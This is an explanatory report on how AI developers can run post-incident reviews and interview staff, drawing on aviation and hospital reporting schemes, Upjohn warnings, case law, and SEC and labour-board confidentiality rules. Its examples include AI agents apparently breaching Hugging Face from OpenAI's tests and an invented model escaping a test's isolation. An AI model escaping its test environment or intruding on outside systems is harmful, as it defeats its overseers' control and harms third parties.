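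Companies that respond by giving lawyers more control may learn less from their accidents. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all, and restricted who inside the company could read the findings. The interviews don't show how common this is, but the motive is easy to understand after Capital One. If only lawyers may share a report, the next response team could be as badly informed as OpenAI's was in early July.

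### The case for blameless review

Airlines had a similar failure in 1974. A TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1975 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, invited confidential reports, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove the names before they analyse a report and send the pilot a dated slip as proof of filing. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes, which the scheme does not cover.

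Pilots also get limited immunity. If the FAA finds a violation by other means, it can record the finding but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, as long as the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not reveal a lack of competence. The pilot must have had no violation on record for the previous five years.

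NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme has received more than two million reports, which shows that people use it but not how many mistakes go unreported. Denmark allows a better comparison because it has figures from before and after a change in the law. In 2001 it made air traffic reports confidential and largely free of punishment, and its air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Controllers had clearly been leaving incidents unreported, but the law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity can't explain the whole increase.

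NASA's scheme protects pilots from the regulator but not from their employer. To protect them from both, many American airlines run a separate programme in which the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA each appoint a member to a committee. If all three members accept a report, neither the airline nor the FAA punishes the pilot for what it reveals. AI developers could copy this, but most of their engineers have no union to appoint the third member.

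Hospitals provide more direct evidence about how colleagues and managers affect candour. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight nursing units at two teaching hospitals. The better-run units had more errors on record, although she had expected them to make fewer. Detected errors ranged from about 2 to almost 24 per 1,000 patient-days. A second researcher, who did not know the figures, studied how openly staff in each unit discussed mistakes, and the most open units were largely those with the highest counts. Edmondson inferred that nurses who feared their managers were hiding errors. With only eight units, the study cannot rule out that some of them really were more dangerous.

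After the US Department of Veterans Affairs reorganised its hospitals' reporting around causes instead of blame, James Bagian and colleagues (2001) found a 30-fold rise in reported events and a 900-fold rise in reports of serious near misses. The department had also trained its staff and promised quick responses, which may have mattered as much as the protection from punishment. Sue Evans and colleagues (2006) asked 773 doctors and nurses in South Australia what stopped them from reporting. Lack of feedback was the most common answer, chosen by about six in ten in each profession.

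It is harder to show that blameless policies make patients safer, or even that hospitals follow them. In a 2018 US government compilation of staff surveys from 630 hospitals, on average only 47% of answers about how hospitals treat mistakes were favourable, the lowest share for any of the 12 topics. Many of those hospitals had endorsed non-punitive reporting for years.

There is good evidence that people report much more when they feel safe and get a response. AI developers need such reports less than hospitals do to spot failures, because they have logs of what their AI agents did. But they still depend on candid answers from staff about why they acted as they did.

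### Mistakes, shortcuts and recklessness

No company can promise to forgive everything. Colleagues would lose faith in a process that treated deleting logs to hide a mistake, or sending a model's weights to a friend, as an honest error. "Just culture" is the usual name for a policy that protects people who report honestly but still punishes some conduct. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, introduced it to American hospitals in a 2001 primer.

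In the version now in common use, a slip, such as typing the wrong server name, calls for sympathy and a better tool, and isn't a firing offence even if the consequences were terrible. Someone who takes a shortcut without seeing the risk, or who believes the risk is justified, needs coaching, and managers should find out what made the shortcut attractive. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason, and it can warrant discipline even if no harm results.

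Dana skipped the second approval to get a stalled test moving. The psychologist James Reason (1997) proposed asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same in her position. If half of Dana's team skipped the approval whenever a test stalled, dismissing her would leave the cause in place. If she had been warned the week before that this setting could let a model out, her decision would look much worse.

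The same test gives a fairly favourable result for OpenAI's on-call staff. Testing had also continued after another team saw the message board in May, and when two groups react the same way, the procedure is more likely to be at fault than either group's judgement.

Companies tend to apply just culture to junior staff, but its definition of recklessness also applies to managers. The executives who continued the tests after the early warning about monitoring knew of a risk that the on-call engineer may not have known about. Whether they were reckless depends on how specific the warning was and whether they had reason to think the risk was small. An inquiry that examines only the engineer's decision would be unjust.

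Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues that the difficult question is who decides whether conduct was acceptable. A manager who wants to be rid of Dana can describe a shortcut as recklessness. The Veterans Affairs hospitals reduce this danger by separating safety reviews from administrative inquiries. If safety reviewers come across a crime or a deliberately unsafe act, they refer it to an administrative inquiry, which has to gather its own evidence and cannot use the safety interviews. SB 53 does not create such a barrier for AI developers, but a company could adopt one and tell staff about it before interviews begin.

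### How companies have treated staff after mistakes

Companies rarely say what happened to an employee who caused an incident, so the public examples probably overrepresent forgiving companies. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted a live database while trying to repair it. GitLab lost about six hours of data and discovered that its backups had not been working. It called the engineer "team-member-1" in its published review and said publicly that the person would keep their job.

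Anthropic took a similar position after it accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026. The company attributed the release to human error without naming anyone. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote that such mistakes are never one person's fault and pointed to a manual step that the team should have automated.

Companies respond differently to concealment than to engineering mistakes. Uber dismissed its security chief, Joe Sullivan, in 2017 for hiding a data breach, and a jury later convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation lost their jobs in October and faced allegations of a breach of trust, not of an engineering mistake. That distinction may not reassure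 colleagues deciding how frankly to answer the next reviewer.

### WilmerHale's review of OpenAI's leadership

OpenAI had already held one inquiry that concerned its most senior people. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back under a largely new board. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, formed a special committee and hired WilmerHale to examine what had happened.

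WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. According to the summary, WilmerHale had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. The dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The old board had acted within its discretion, but too quickly and without a full inquiry, and Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared its confidence in Altman and gave him a seat.

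OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so readers of the summary cannot tell what conduct WilmerHale considered or how close it came to requiring dismissal. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, complained in *The Economist* in May 2024 that neither employees nor the public had received the report. *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that WilmerHale had delivered its findings only in oral briefings. If so, there was no written report to leak or subpoena, and employees who had risked criticising their chief executive could not check whether the lawyers had passed on their evidence.

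The review led to one practical change, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. OpenAI announced that it would create the hotline when it released the review's summary, and the hotline, called the Integrity Line, was in its published policy that October.

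## Interviewing employees and telling them whose lawyer is asking

The people WilmerHale interviewed about Sam Altman were talking to lawyers who worked for a committee of OpenAI's board. Employees can easily forget whom the lawyer works for, because the lawyer is friendly, management has asked everyone to help, and the conversation is confidential, so it feels much like talking to their own lawyer. An Upjohn warning is a statement at the start of such an interview that the lawyer represents the company, not the employee, and that the company controls the attorney-client privilege.

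### The invitation

An engineer usually learns of an interview from a calendar entry or a short message. American law rarely requires private employers to give notice of an interview or explain what it is about, according to Chambers' practitioner guide *HR Internal Investigations 2026*. The guide recommends telling the subject of an investigation that it is under way, what it is for, and whether the investigator is an employee or outside counsel.

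Companies often prefer to say little before an interview, because long notice gives people time to compare accounts or delete messages. But an engineer who has to explain a decision from weeks earlier needs some time to remember it. When OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, the on-call staff's advice of 27 June was already more than three weeks old. A company can deal with both problems by naming the topic in the invitation and ordering the employee to keep all messages. In the interview, it can ask for the employee's unaided account before showing them the logs, because reading the logs first makes it hard to separate what they knew at the time from what they learned later.

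Employees have no general right to bring a lawyer or a friend to an interview. Union members may ask for a representative when the interview could lead to discipline, but few AI engineers belong to a union. An employee with a disability may be entitled to a support person. In Britain, workers may bring a colleague or union representative to a disciplinary hearing, but not to an interview that only gathers facts.

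### Where the warning comes from

In 1976 accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, an American drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a questionnaire to the company's managers abroad. He and outside lawyers then interviewed those managers and some 33 other people. Upjohn voluntarily reported the payments to the authorities but refused the tax agency's demand for the questionnaires and interview notes.

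In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a federal appeals court's ruling that attorney-client privilege covered only the "control group", the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. The justices reasoned that junior and middle-ranking employees can get a company into serious legal trouble, so they often have the facts its lawyers need. A lawyer who could speak confidentially only with executives might never find out what happened. The ruling still left the tax agency with evidence, because it had already interviewed about 25 of the employees itself.

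The justices relied on the fact that the employees had spoken to company lawyers on their superiors' orders, about their own duties, knowing that the company wanted legal advice, and that Upjohn had kept the answers confidential. The opinion contains no warning. Lawyers developed one afterwards, and it protects the company at least as much as the employee. They wanted it partly to show that employees understood the purpose of the interview, and partly to keep the company free to disclose what employees had said, because prosecutors give credit for disclosure. An employee who could claim to be the lawyer's client might block the disclosure.

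California's state courts apply their own law of privilege, and in *Snider v. Superior Court* (2003) an appeals court there declined to follow the U.S. Supreme Court on state-law grounds. Under *Chadbourne*, the California ruling on an employer's dominant purpose, an employee who did nothing more than witness an event is an independent witness, whose statement is not privileged even if the employer required it for its lawyer. A colleague of Dana's who just happened to see the log entry might be told that the interview is privileged, although in a California state court only the separate protection for lawyers' notes would apply.

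### What a sound warning contains

The best-known model text is in the ABA WCCC Working Group's *Upjohn Warnings* (2009), the work of a task force of white-collar crime lawyers at the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. Its warning has these parts:

- The lawyers represent the company and do not represent the employee.
- They are collecting facts so that they can give the company legal advice.
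- The conversation is privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company alone.
- The company may give up the privilege and pass on what the employee says, for example to regulators or prosecutors, without asking or telling the employee.
- The employee should keep the questions and answers confidential, except from a lawyer of their own, but may discuss the underlying facts.
- The employee may ask questions, and must say whether they are willing to go on.

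Companies should not copy the 2009 version of the confidentiality part, because the law now limits the confidentiality they may ask of employees, particularly when an employee wants to speak to a government agency.

The task force advised lawyers to read the warning aloud from a prepared text before the first question and to record in their notes that they had done so. Few lawyers ask for a signature, since a form can make a cooperative witness nervous. The task force also suggested telling employees that they can hire a lawyer and that the authorities may treat a lie to company counsel as a crime. In 2004, executives of the software company Computer Associates pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after lying to the company's outside lawyers, who had passed their false statements on to the government.

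Some lawyers weaken the warning because they fear it will stop employees from talking. The task force reported that employees rarely refuse to talk after hearing it, even when talking is against their interests, because they worry more about being dismissed for not cooperating. This is practising lawyers' impression, not a measurement, and it doesn't show whether employees who do talk say less.

### What the professional rules require

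Lawyers' rules of conduct require less than the model warning provides. Under Model Rule 1.13(f), reproduced in the American Bar Association's *Organization as Client* (2022), a company's lawyer must explain who the client is once the lawyer knows, or should know, that the company's interests are adverse to the employee's. Under Model Rule 4.3, when dealing with anyone who has no lawyer, the company's lawyer may not pretend to be neutral and must try to correct a misunderstanding about their role. If that person's interests conflict with the company's, or could reasonably come to conflict, the only legal advice the lawyer may give them is to get a lawyer.

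States adopt their own versions of the ABA's rules. California's Rule 1.13(f), in the State Bar of California's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), has the same trigger as the ABA's. Its Rule 4.3, in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 4. Transactions with Persons Other than Clients* (2018), is weaker. It bans legal advice only if the lawyer knows or should know that the person's interests conflict with the client's, not if they might conflict. Under the rule, the lawyer "may, but is not required to" suggest that the person get a lawyer, so a California lawyer who can see that an engineer is heading for trouble doesn't have to say so.

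Neither set of rules requires a lawyer to mention prosecutors. The duty to identify the client also arises only when the client's and the employee's interests diverge, and at the start of an interview it may be unclear whether the engineer's conduct was the problem. If lawyers give everyone the full warning, they don't have to guess.

The rules are written for lawyers, but in a technical inquiry other people ask many of the questions. An engineer going through logs with a security consultant may not realise that this is a legal interview. Chambers advises that investigators working at counsel's direction should give the warning too. At OpenAI, those investigators would include CrowdStrike's staff.

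### When the warning is vague or unrecorded

In 2001 the internet company AOL investigated its dealings with the business PurchasePro. Its lawyers, some of them from a predecessor of WilmerHale, interviewed three employees. The lawyers explained that they represented AOL and that AOL controlled the attorney-client privilege, but said they could also represent the employees as long as no conflict appeared. One man asked whether he needed his own lawyer, and AOL's lawyer told him that they did not recommend it.

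Three years later a grand jury demanded the interview records. AOL agreed to hand them over, and the three employees tried to stop it. They lost in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena: Under Seal* (2005), decided by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. The court distinguished "we can represent you" from "we do represent you". The employees had neither asked for nor received personal legal advice, and they knew that AOL could disclose what they said. One of them, Kent Wakeford, later agreed with AOL to share confidential legal material, but this did not help him because the agreement came months after the interviews.

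The judges still disapproved of the "watered-down" warnings, calling them "a potential legal and ethical mine field". If the lawyers had taken on the employees as clients, they could not have dropped them when a conflict arose and kept working for AOL. They would have had to stop representing all of them, including AOL, and keep everyone's secrets.

*United States v. Ruehle*, which Judge Tallman (2009) decided for the Ninth Circuit, concerned an interview at Broadcom, a California chip maker that was reviewing whether it had backdated stock options. On 1 June 2006 two lawyers from its outside firm, Irell & Manella, interviewed the chief financial officer, William Ruehle. The firm had recently represented him in another lawsuit, and shareholders had just sued him over the options. Both lawyers testified that they had given an Upjohn warning, but neither had made a note of it and Ruehle did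 not remember one, so nobody could prove what they had said.

The trial judge believed Ruehle, barred prosecutors from using the interview and referred the firm to the state bar for possible discipline. He said that even the warning the lawyers described would have been inadequate, because they never told Ruehle that his words could reach the government in a criminal case against him.

The Ninth Circuit accepted that Ruehle had reasonably thought the firm was representing him, but still ruled against him because the privilege protects only statements made in confidence. Ruehle had helped plan the review and admitted knowing that the firm would pass its factual findings to Broadcom's auditors. His surprise that the findings also reached prosecutors made no difference. The trial judge later dismissed the charges because of misconduct by the prosecutors.

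Tallman stressed that Ruehle was "no ordinary Broadcom employee". An engineer who had attended no planning meetings could argue more convincingly that they spoke in confidence, but would probably lack Ruehle's history with the law firm. In *United States v. Graf* (2010), the Ninth Circuit adopted a stricter test for employees who claim a personal attorney-client privilege. Among other things, they must show that they sought legal advice for themselves, made this clear to the lawyer, and were not discussing the company's general affairs. An engineer interviewed about a test run would almost certainly not meet these requirements.

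Two other cases described by the ABA WCCC Working Group ended the same way, one involving a partner at the accounting firm KPMG and the other a campaign manager for the Teamsters union. Courts criticize lawyers for bad warnings but seldom give the employee control of the statement. An engineer who heard no warning should therefore assume that the company can use anything they said.

### Questioning an on-call engineer

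In the invented case of Dana, someone else had an earlier chance to catch the escaped connection. At 11:40 on Sunday night an alert reached Owen, the engineer on call. He wrote "checked destination, known false alarm" in the incident log and let the run continue. The company hires outside counsel, and on Thursday two lawyers meet Owen. One of them reads from a card:

> "We're lawyers for the company. We aren't your lawyers, and we can't advise you. We want to find out what happened on Sunday night so that we can advise the company. This conversation is privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company. The company can share what you tell us with anyone, including regulators and prosecutors, without your agreement and without telling you. Please keep our questions and your answers private. You can still talk about the facts, speak to a lawyer of your own, or go to a government agency about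 any of this. Is anything unclear? Are you willing to continue?"

Owen says he is. The other lawyer writes down the time and the fact that the warning was given.

The interviewer first asks Owen what he saw when the alert came in. He says it looked like the eleven others he had received that month, all caused by a faulty rule. The interviewer then asks whether he could have stopped the run himself. Owen says he thought only the owner of the test could, and he didn't want to wake her for a twelfth false alarm. So far, Owen is a witness. His answers show that the company should fix the noisy alert and clarify who may stop a test.

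The lawyers' third question is harder: "Your entry says you checked the destination, but the access records show that nobody opened the network log until Dana did on Monday. How did you check it?" They are now asking whether Owen made a false record, so he has become a subject.

If the lawyers already had the access records, Owen was a subject before the interview began, and they should have told him that his own handling of the alert was under review. If the records turned up only during the interview, the fair course is to pause, explain that his conduct is now in question, repeat the warning and offer him time to find a lawyer. California's rules don't require all of that, since the lawyers have already told him who their client is. Pausing is still the better choice in most cases, because the company may later have to defend a dismissal based on this answer, and Owen's colleagues will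 hear how the lawyers treated him. Some investigators would continue instead, because a first answer may be the most honest one and Owen's lawyer will probably advise him to say less.

His reply could affect his job more than the decision to let the run continue. If he recognised the address from earlier alerts and typed "checked" out of habit, he was careless. But if he insists that he opened the log, and the records correctly show that he didn't, he has lied to the company's lawyers. Many employers would dismiss him for that, and it could become a criminal matter if the lie reached prosecutors.

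The records could also be wrong or incomplete. Owen may have looked at the address on a dashboard that doesn't record who views it. Investigators should test such explanations instead of judging him by how nervous he looks. Mesco, Ayers and colleagues (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, warn that people under acute stress can lose track of the order of events, and that neurodivergent employees may seem evasive when they are not. They recommend relying on documents and other independent evidence. AI developers have plenty of such evidence, so they have less excuse than most employers for relying on a witness's manner.

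### The notes and the follow-up

Before Owen leaves, the lawyers should ask whether he has anything to add, who else they should speak to, and whether he has relevant documents. They should also tell him that the company forbids retaliation against people who take part, and whom to contact if he experiences it. If he asks to stop early, Chambers advises against pressuring him to continue.

One of the lawyers then writes a memorandum. American lawyers often prefer a summary to a recording, because notes that contain a lawyer's thinking are better protected from disclosure. Thomas's notes at Upjohn included his views on which answers mattered, and the justices held that the tax agency had to show much more than ordinary need to get them. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Coito v. Superior Court* (2012), giving absolute protection to witness statements that would reveal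 a lawyer's impressions and weaker protection to other statements that a lawyer obtains.

Owen cannot correct a memorandum that he never sees. Ruehle's words reached the government in an even less reliable way. Federal agents telephoned the two Irell lawyers about a year after the interview and wrote up what the lawyers remembered.

Owen can write his own account for his own lawyer soon afterwards, and send the company a written correction if he realises he made a mistake. He should not record the interview secretly, because in California it is a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. In Britain and the EU, data protection law would let him ask for his personal information in the notes, although British law exempts privileged material.

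If the company acts against an employee, he should ask for the reasons in writing. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that he was given the reasons only verbally (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

### When an employee needs a lawyer, and who pays

An engineer who is only explaining how a monitoring tool works seldom needs a lawyer. Owen needs one because the investigating lawyers are examining his decisions. Someone who warned managers before the incident may also need one, because their evidence could hurt the company and an attorney general may want to hear it.

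Employees often ask the company's lawyers whether they need a lawyer of their own. The ABA WCCC Working Group advises counsel to reply that they cannot advise on this but that the employee is free to hire one. AOL's lawyers made the mistake of answering the question. Many employees decline a lawyer even when offered the chance, because they want to be seen as team players.

Once Owen hires a lawyer, California's Rule 4.2 bars the company's lawyers from discussing the matter with him, directly or through a go-between, unless his lawyer agrees. The rule does not stop Owen's manager from talking to him about it.

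Section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires employers to cover employees' necessary expenses and losses that result directly from doing their jobs or following instructions. This applies even to unlawful instructions, unless the employee believed they were unlawful at the time. Employees cannot waive this right. If a victim of the escaped model sued Owen over his work that night, the company would normally have to pay for his defence.

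The statute is less helpful before anyone has sued, because the company can argue that Owen didn't need a lawyer to answer questions at work. It also doesn't require the company to pay for his side of a dispute with the company itself. If Owen refuses a lawyer the company offers, he may have to pay for his own. In *Carter v. Entercom Sacramento* (2013), a radio station employee turned down the defence lawyer his employer had provided and hired his own. A California appeals court held that the employer did not have to reimburse him.

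Companies can pay more of an employee's legal fees than the law requires, and senior executives often have a contractual right to this. For ordinary engineers it usually depends on company policy, so Owen should get any promise in writing before running up a bill. He should also ask whether he would have to repay the money if the inquiry went against him.

A company that expects many interviews may hire one independent lawyer, known as pool counsel, to represent a group of employees. The lawyer owes loyalty to the employees even though the company pays. California requires the clients' informed written consent to this and forbids the company from interfering with the lawyer's judgement. Pool counsel works well for several engineers who simply saw the same logs, but badly if one of them is likely to blame another.

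A company that pays for an employee's lawyer can still have influence by threatening to stop paying. Under pressure from federal prosecutors, KPMG capped the legal fees it would pay for each employee at $400,000, made payment conditional on cooperation with the government, and stopped paying for anyone who was charged. In 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against 13 former partners and employees because of the prosecutors' pressure on KPMG. The Justice Department has since told prosecutors not to hold a company's payment of employees' legal fees against it.

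The cheapest arrangement is joint representation, in which the company's lawyers also represent the employee. Model Rule 1.13(g) and its California counterpart allow it, subject to the rules on conflicts of interest. If those rules require the company's consent, someone other than that employee must give it. Joint representation can suit a witness who has to testify before a regulator and whose account matches the company's. But if Owen's interests later diverge from the company's, the lawyers may have to stop representing either of them, and he will have to find a new lawyer in the middle of the investigation. He should not accept this arrangement from the people who are investigating him.

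### Refusing an interview

Like Dana, Owen cannot rely on a right to silence. Many employers have written policies that require cooperation, and American courts have routinely upheld dismissals for refusing, according to Chambers. The investigators can also carry on without him and take his refusal into account when deciding whether to believe him. If his colleagues blame him for the decision to continue the test, the investigators will not have heard his side.

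A dismissed AI engineer can lose unvested shares worth more than several years' salary. One on an H-1B work visa normally has no more than 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

Federal labour law may protect an employee who declines to answer questions about organising with colleagues over working conditions, even in a workplace without a union. A company that disciplines a whistleblower for not cooperating risks a retaliation claim. If the person who reported a danger refuses to take part, Chambers advises the company to investigate the report anyway.

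An employee also has a stronger position if the government is effectively running the company's inquiry. In 2019 a federal judge in New York found that the authorities had outsourced much of their investigation of a trader, Gavin Black, to his employer, Deutsche Bank, whose staff had to answer questions or risk losing their jobs. The judge treated Black's answers as compelled by the government but gave him no relief, because prosecutors had not used them against him at trial. State officials have demanded documents from OpenAI, which falls far short of running its investigation. If they began choosing which engineers the company interviewed and what it asked them, employees could also object that the government had compelled their answers.

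Owen would usually do better to ask for a postponement than to refuse the interview. A few days would let him find a lawyer and reread his messages, and the company would find it hard to call the request insubordination. His lawyer can ask what the interview will cover, whether Owen is a subject, and whether the company has promised his statement to anyone.

A company has much less power over former employees because it can't dismiss them for refusing an interview. An engineer who has moved to a rival developer can ignore the request unless a severance agreement requires cooperation, and the investigation may then lack the account of the person who knew the failed system best. Seven of the 86 employees whom Upjohn's lawyers interviewed had already left the company, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether attorney-client privilege covered their interviews. The Ninth Circuit has since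 extended the privilege to former employees.

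## What employees may be told to keep confidential

By the end of the interview, the lawyers have asked Owen to keep their questions and his answers private. He also signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined the company, and if he resigns, the company may offer him money to sign another. There are four separate duties, each with its own limits, but employees in his position often treat them as one and conclude that they can't talk to anyone about anything.

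Interview secrecy is an employer's instruction not to discuss an interview or an inquiry. Attorney-client privilege covers what Owen and the company's lawyers said to each other, but not what happened on Sunday night. A trade secret, such as a model's weights, is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law protects it even if Owen hasn't signed anything. A non-disparagement term is a promise not to criticise the company, even truthfully and from public facts, and it binds Owen only if he agreed to it.

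If Owen tells Dana what the lawyers asked him, he has ignored the interview instruction and may have weakened the company's claim to privilege. If he tells her only that he had received eleven false alarms that month, he has revealed nothing privileged, though a badly written instruction might forbid that too. If he sends the monitoring code to a friend at a rival developer, he has probably disclosed a trade secret. If he leaves the company and complains on a podcast that it overworks its on-call staff, he has probably broken only a non-disparagement term, which may be unlawful.

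### Why investigators ask for secrecy

Confidentiality helps investigators get each witness's own memory. If Owen describes the access records to a colleague whom the lawyers have not yet met, she may come to "remember" a log entry that she never saw. A colleague with something to hide could use what Owen says to prepare an answer or delete messages. Secrecy also protects Dana, whom colleagues could identify by comparing the questions they were asked, and it protects Owen's reputation if the inquiry clears him. According to JD Supra, the federal labour board accepted several of these reasons when it reconsidered the subject in 2019, and added that a witness can point to the rule when colleagues press them to reveal what they said.

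But secrecy also stops employees from getting advice and from learning that others have the same complaint. In a technical inquiry, it could leave a response team as badly informed as OpenAI's was in early July 2026, although there is no evidence that an interview instruction caused that team's lack of information.

Chambers advises investigators to ask employees whether they agree to confidentiality, and to tell them that investigators can't fully guarantee it in return because the company may have to pass on their answers. American employers don't usually use formal non-disclosure agreements in internal investigations, partly because the labour board keeps changing its position.

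### The SEC's rule and KBR's form

Rule 21F-17, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, forbids any person to "take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for agreements about information from a lawyer's representation of a client, so that companies can keep legal advice private. Once an employee has contacted SEC staff, the rule's second part, reproduced in FindLaw's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, allows the staff to talk to that employee without asking the company's lawyers.

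The SEC first enforced the rule against restrictive wording in April 2015, in a case against KBR, the defence contractor that had fought to keep the records of its inquiry from Harry Barko. At the start of interviews in its internal investigations, KBR had witnesses sign a form that prohibited them from discussing the interview or its subject matter without the law department's prior authorisation, and warned that they could be dismissed if they did. KBR had used the form since before the rule existed.

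The SEC (2015) knew of no case in which KBR had stopped anyone from contacting the agency, but it objected that employees who needed permission from company lawyers might never do so. KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the charge. It added a sentence to the form telling employees that they could report to federal agencies without approval or fear of retaliation. According to the law firm Seyfarth, KBR also had to notify people who had signed the old version.

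Nine months earlier, the D.C. Circuit had counted the same kind of instruction in KBR's favour, treating the need for the general counsel's permission as a sign that employees knew the inquiry was legal and confidential. WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* complained that the SEC's order left companies unsure how to protect privileged conversations. That is a fair worry, but KBR's form covered the subject matter of the interview as well as the conversation, and a narrower form could have protected the conversation.

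The lawyer Keith Paul Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls the rule "outrageously broad" because it applies to anyone who takes any action to impede a report. That breadth matters to AI developers because many are very large but privately held. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

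The rule protects only reports about possible securities violations, and an agent escaping from a test isn't itself a securities violation. But if a developer told investors that its tests were isolated when its engineers knew they weren't, it might have misled the investors, and an employee could report that to the SEC.

### What the labour board allows

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees' right to act together over their working conditions in most private workplaces, with or without a union. Owen uses this right if he and two other on-call engineers compare how the lawyers treated them, or complain together about the faulty alert that keeps waking them. An order to say nothing about an inquiry may therefore be unlawful. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that applies the Act, has repeatedly changed its position on such orders, because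 the president nominates its members and new majorities overturn old rulings.

From 2015, employers had to justify secrecy about investigations case by case. A Republican majority dropped that requirement in the NLRB's *Apogee Retail LLC d/b/a Unique Thrift Store and Kathy Johnson* (2019). Apogee had one rule telling employees to "maintain confidentiality" about investigations and another banning "unauthorized discussion" of them with colleagues. According to the NLRB's *Board Approves Greater Confidentiality in Workplace Investigations* (2019), the majority held that secrecy rules are generally lawful if they last only as long as the investigation. Apogee's rules had no such limit, so the Board sent the case back for further consideration. According to JD Supra, employers needed a separate justification to require secrecy after an investigation closed.

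The NLRB changed direction in *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628* (2023), under the chairmanship of Lauren McFerran, who had dissented in Apogee. The Board now reads a rule from the perspective of a layperson who depends on the job and is thinking of acting with colleagues. If that person could reasonably understand the rule to forbid such action, it is presumptively unlawful, whatever the employer meant by it. The employer can still defend the rule by proving that it serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule could not serve. The majority refused to treat rules requiring secrecy during an open investigation as always lawful. The one dissenter argued that employers could no longer know in advance which rules were allowed, and predicted that nobody would be able to draft rules narrowly enough to comply.

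The Board may soon overturn Stericycle. It regained a 3–1 Republican majority in August 2026, and on 26 August its general counsel, Crystal Carey, confirmed in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) that she was asking the members to overturn the decision in a case against Honeywell. She told regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime. On 23 September the new majority overturned a precedent for the first time, in a decision about abusive language by employees, and Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026) predicts more reversals. Stericycle was still binding on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026).

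Carey can decline to prosecute a complaint, and no court can review that decision. Employees cannot sue under the Act themselves, so the legal rule that protects Owen may do little for him in practice. Even if he won, the usual remedy would be an order to withdraw the employer's unlawful rule, and the employer could then write a narrower one. If the Board returns to the older test, it will weigh the employer's reasons against the effect on employees without starting from a presumption, as Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board To Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* describes. A company that asks for secrecy only until the interviews end, and gives a good reason, should be reasonably safe under either test.

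### Supervisors, and concerns about the public

The Act excludes supervisors. A supervisor is someone with authority to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such steps, if doing so takes independent judgement. Any one of these powers is enough, and job titles aren't decisive. Owen's manager, who writes his performance review and recommends his pay, is probably a supervisor. The engineer who owns the test run and tells Owen which alerts to watch probably isn't, unless she is accountable for his performance and uses independent judgement in directing him. The Act also excludes managers who make company policy, independent contractors and some staff who work on confidential labour-relations matters.

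A company could therefore give Owen's manager a much stricter secrecy instruction than it gives Owen. Rule 21F-17 and the trade-secret and California laws below would still protect the manager, because none of them excludes supervisors.

Even Owen's rights under the Act have a serious gap, because the Act protects action for the benefit of employees and many worries about AI concern other people. In a 2004 case, Orchard Park Health Care Center, the Board found that two nursing home employees were not protected when they called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had called for the residents' benefit. Engineers who discuss whether a model could attack a power grid might also be unprotected. They would have a stronger claim to protection if they were also complaining that managers had left them to run unsafe tests without enough staff.

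### Giving a trade secret to the government or a lawyer

To show a regulator that a model escaped, Dana might need to hand over logs that reveal how the company tests its models. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) protects her from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. If she sues over retaliation, she may give it to her lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal.

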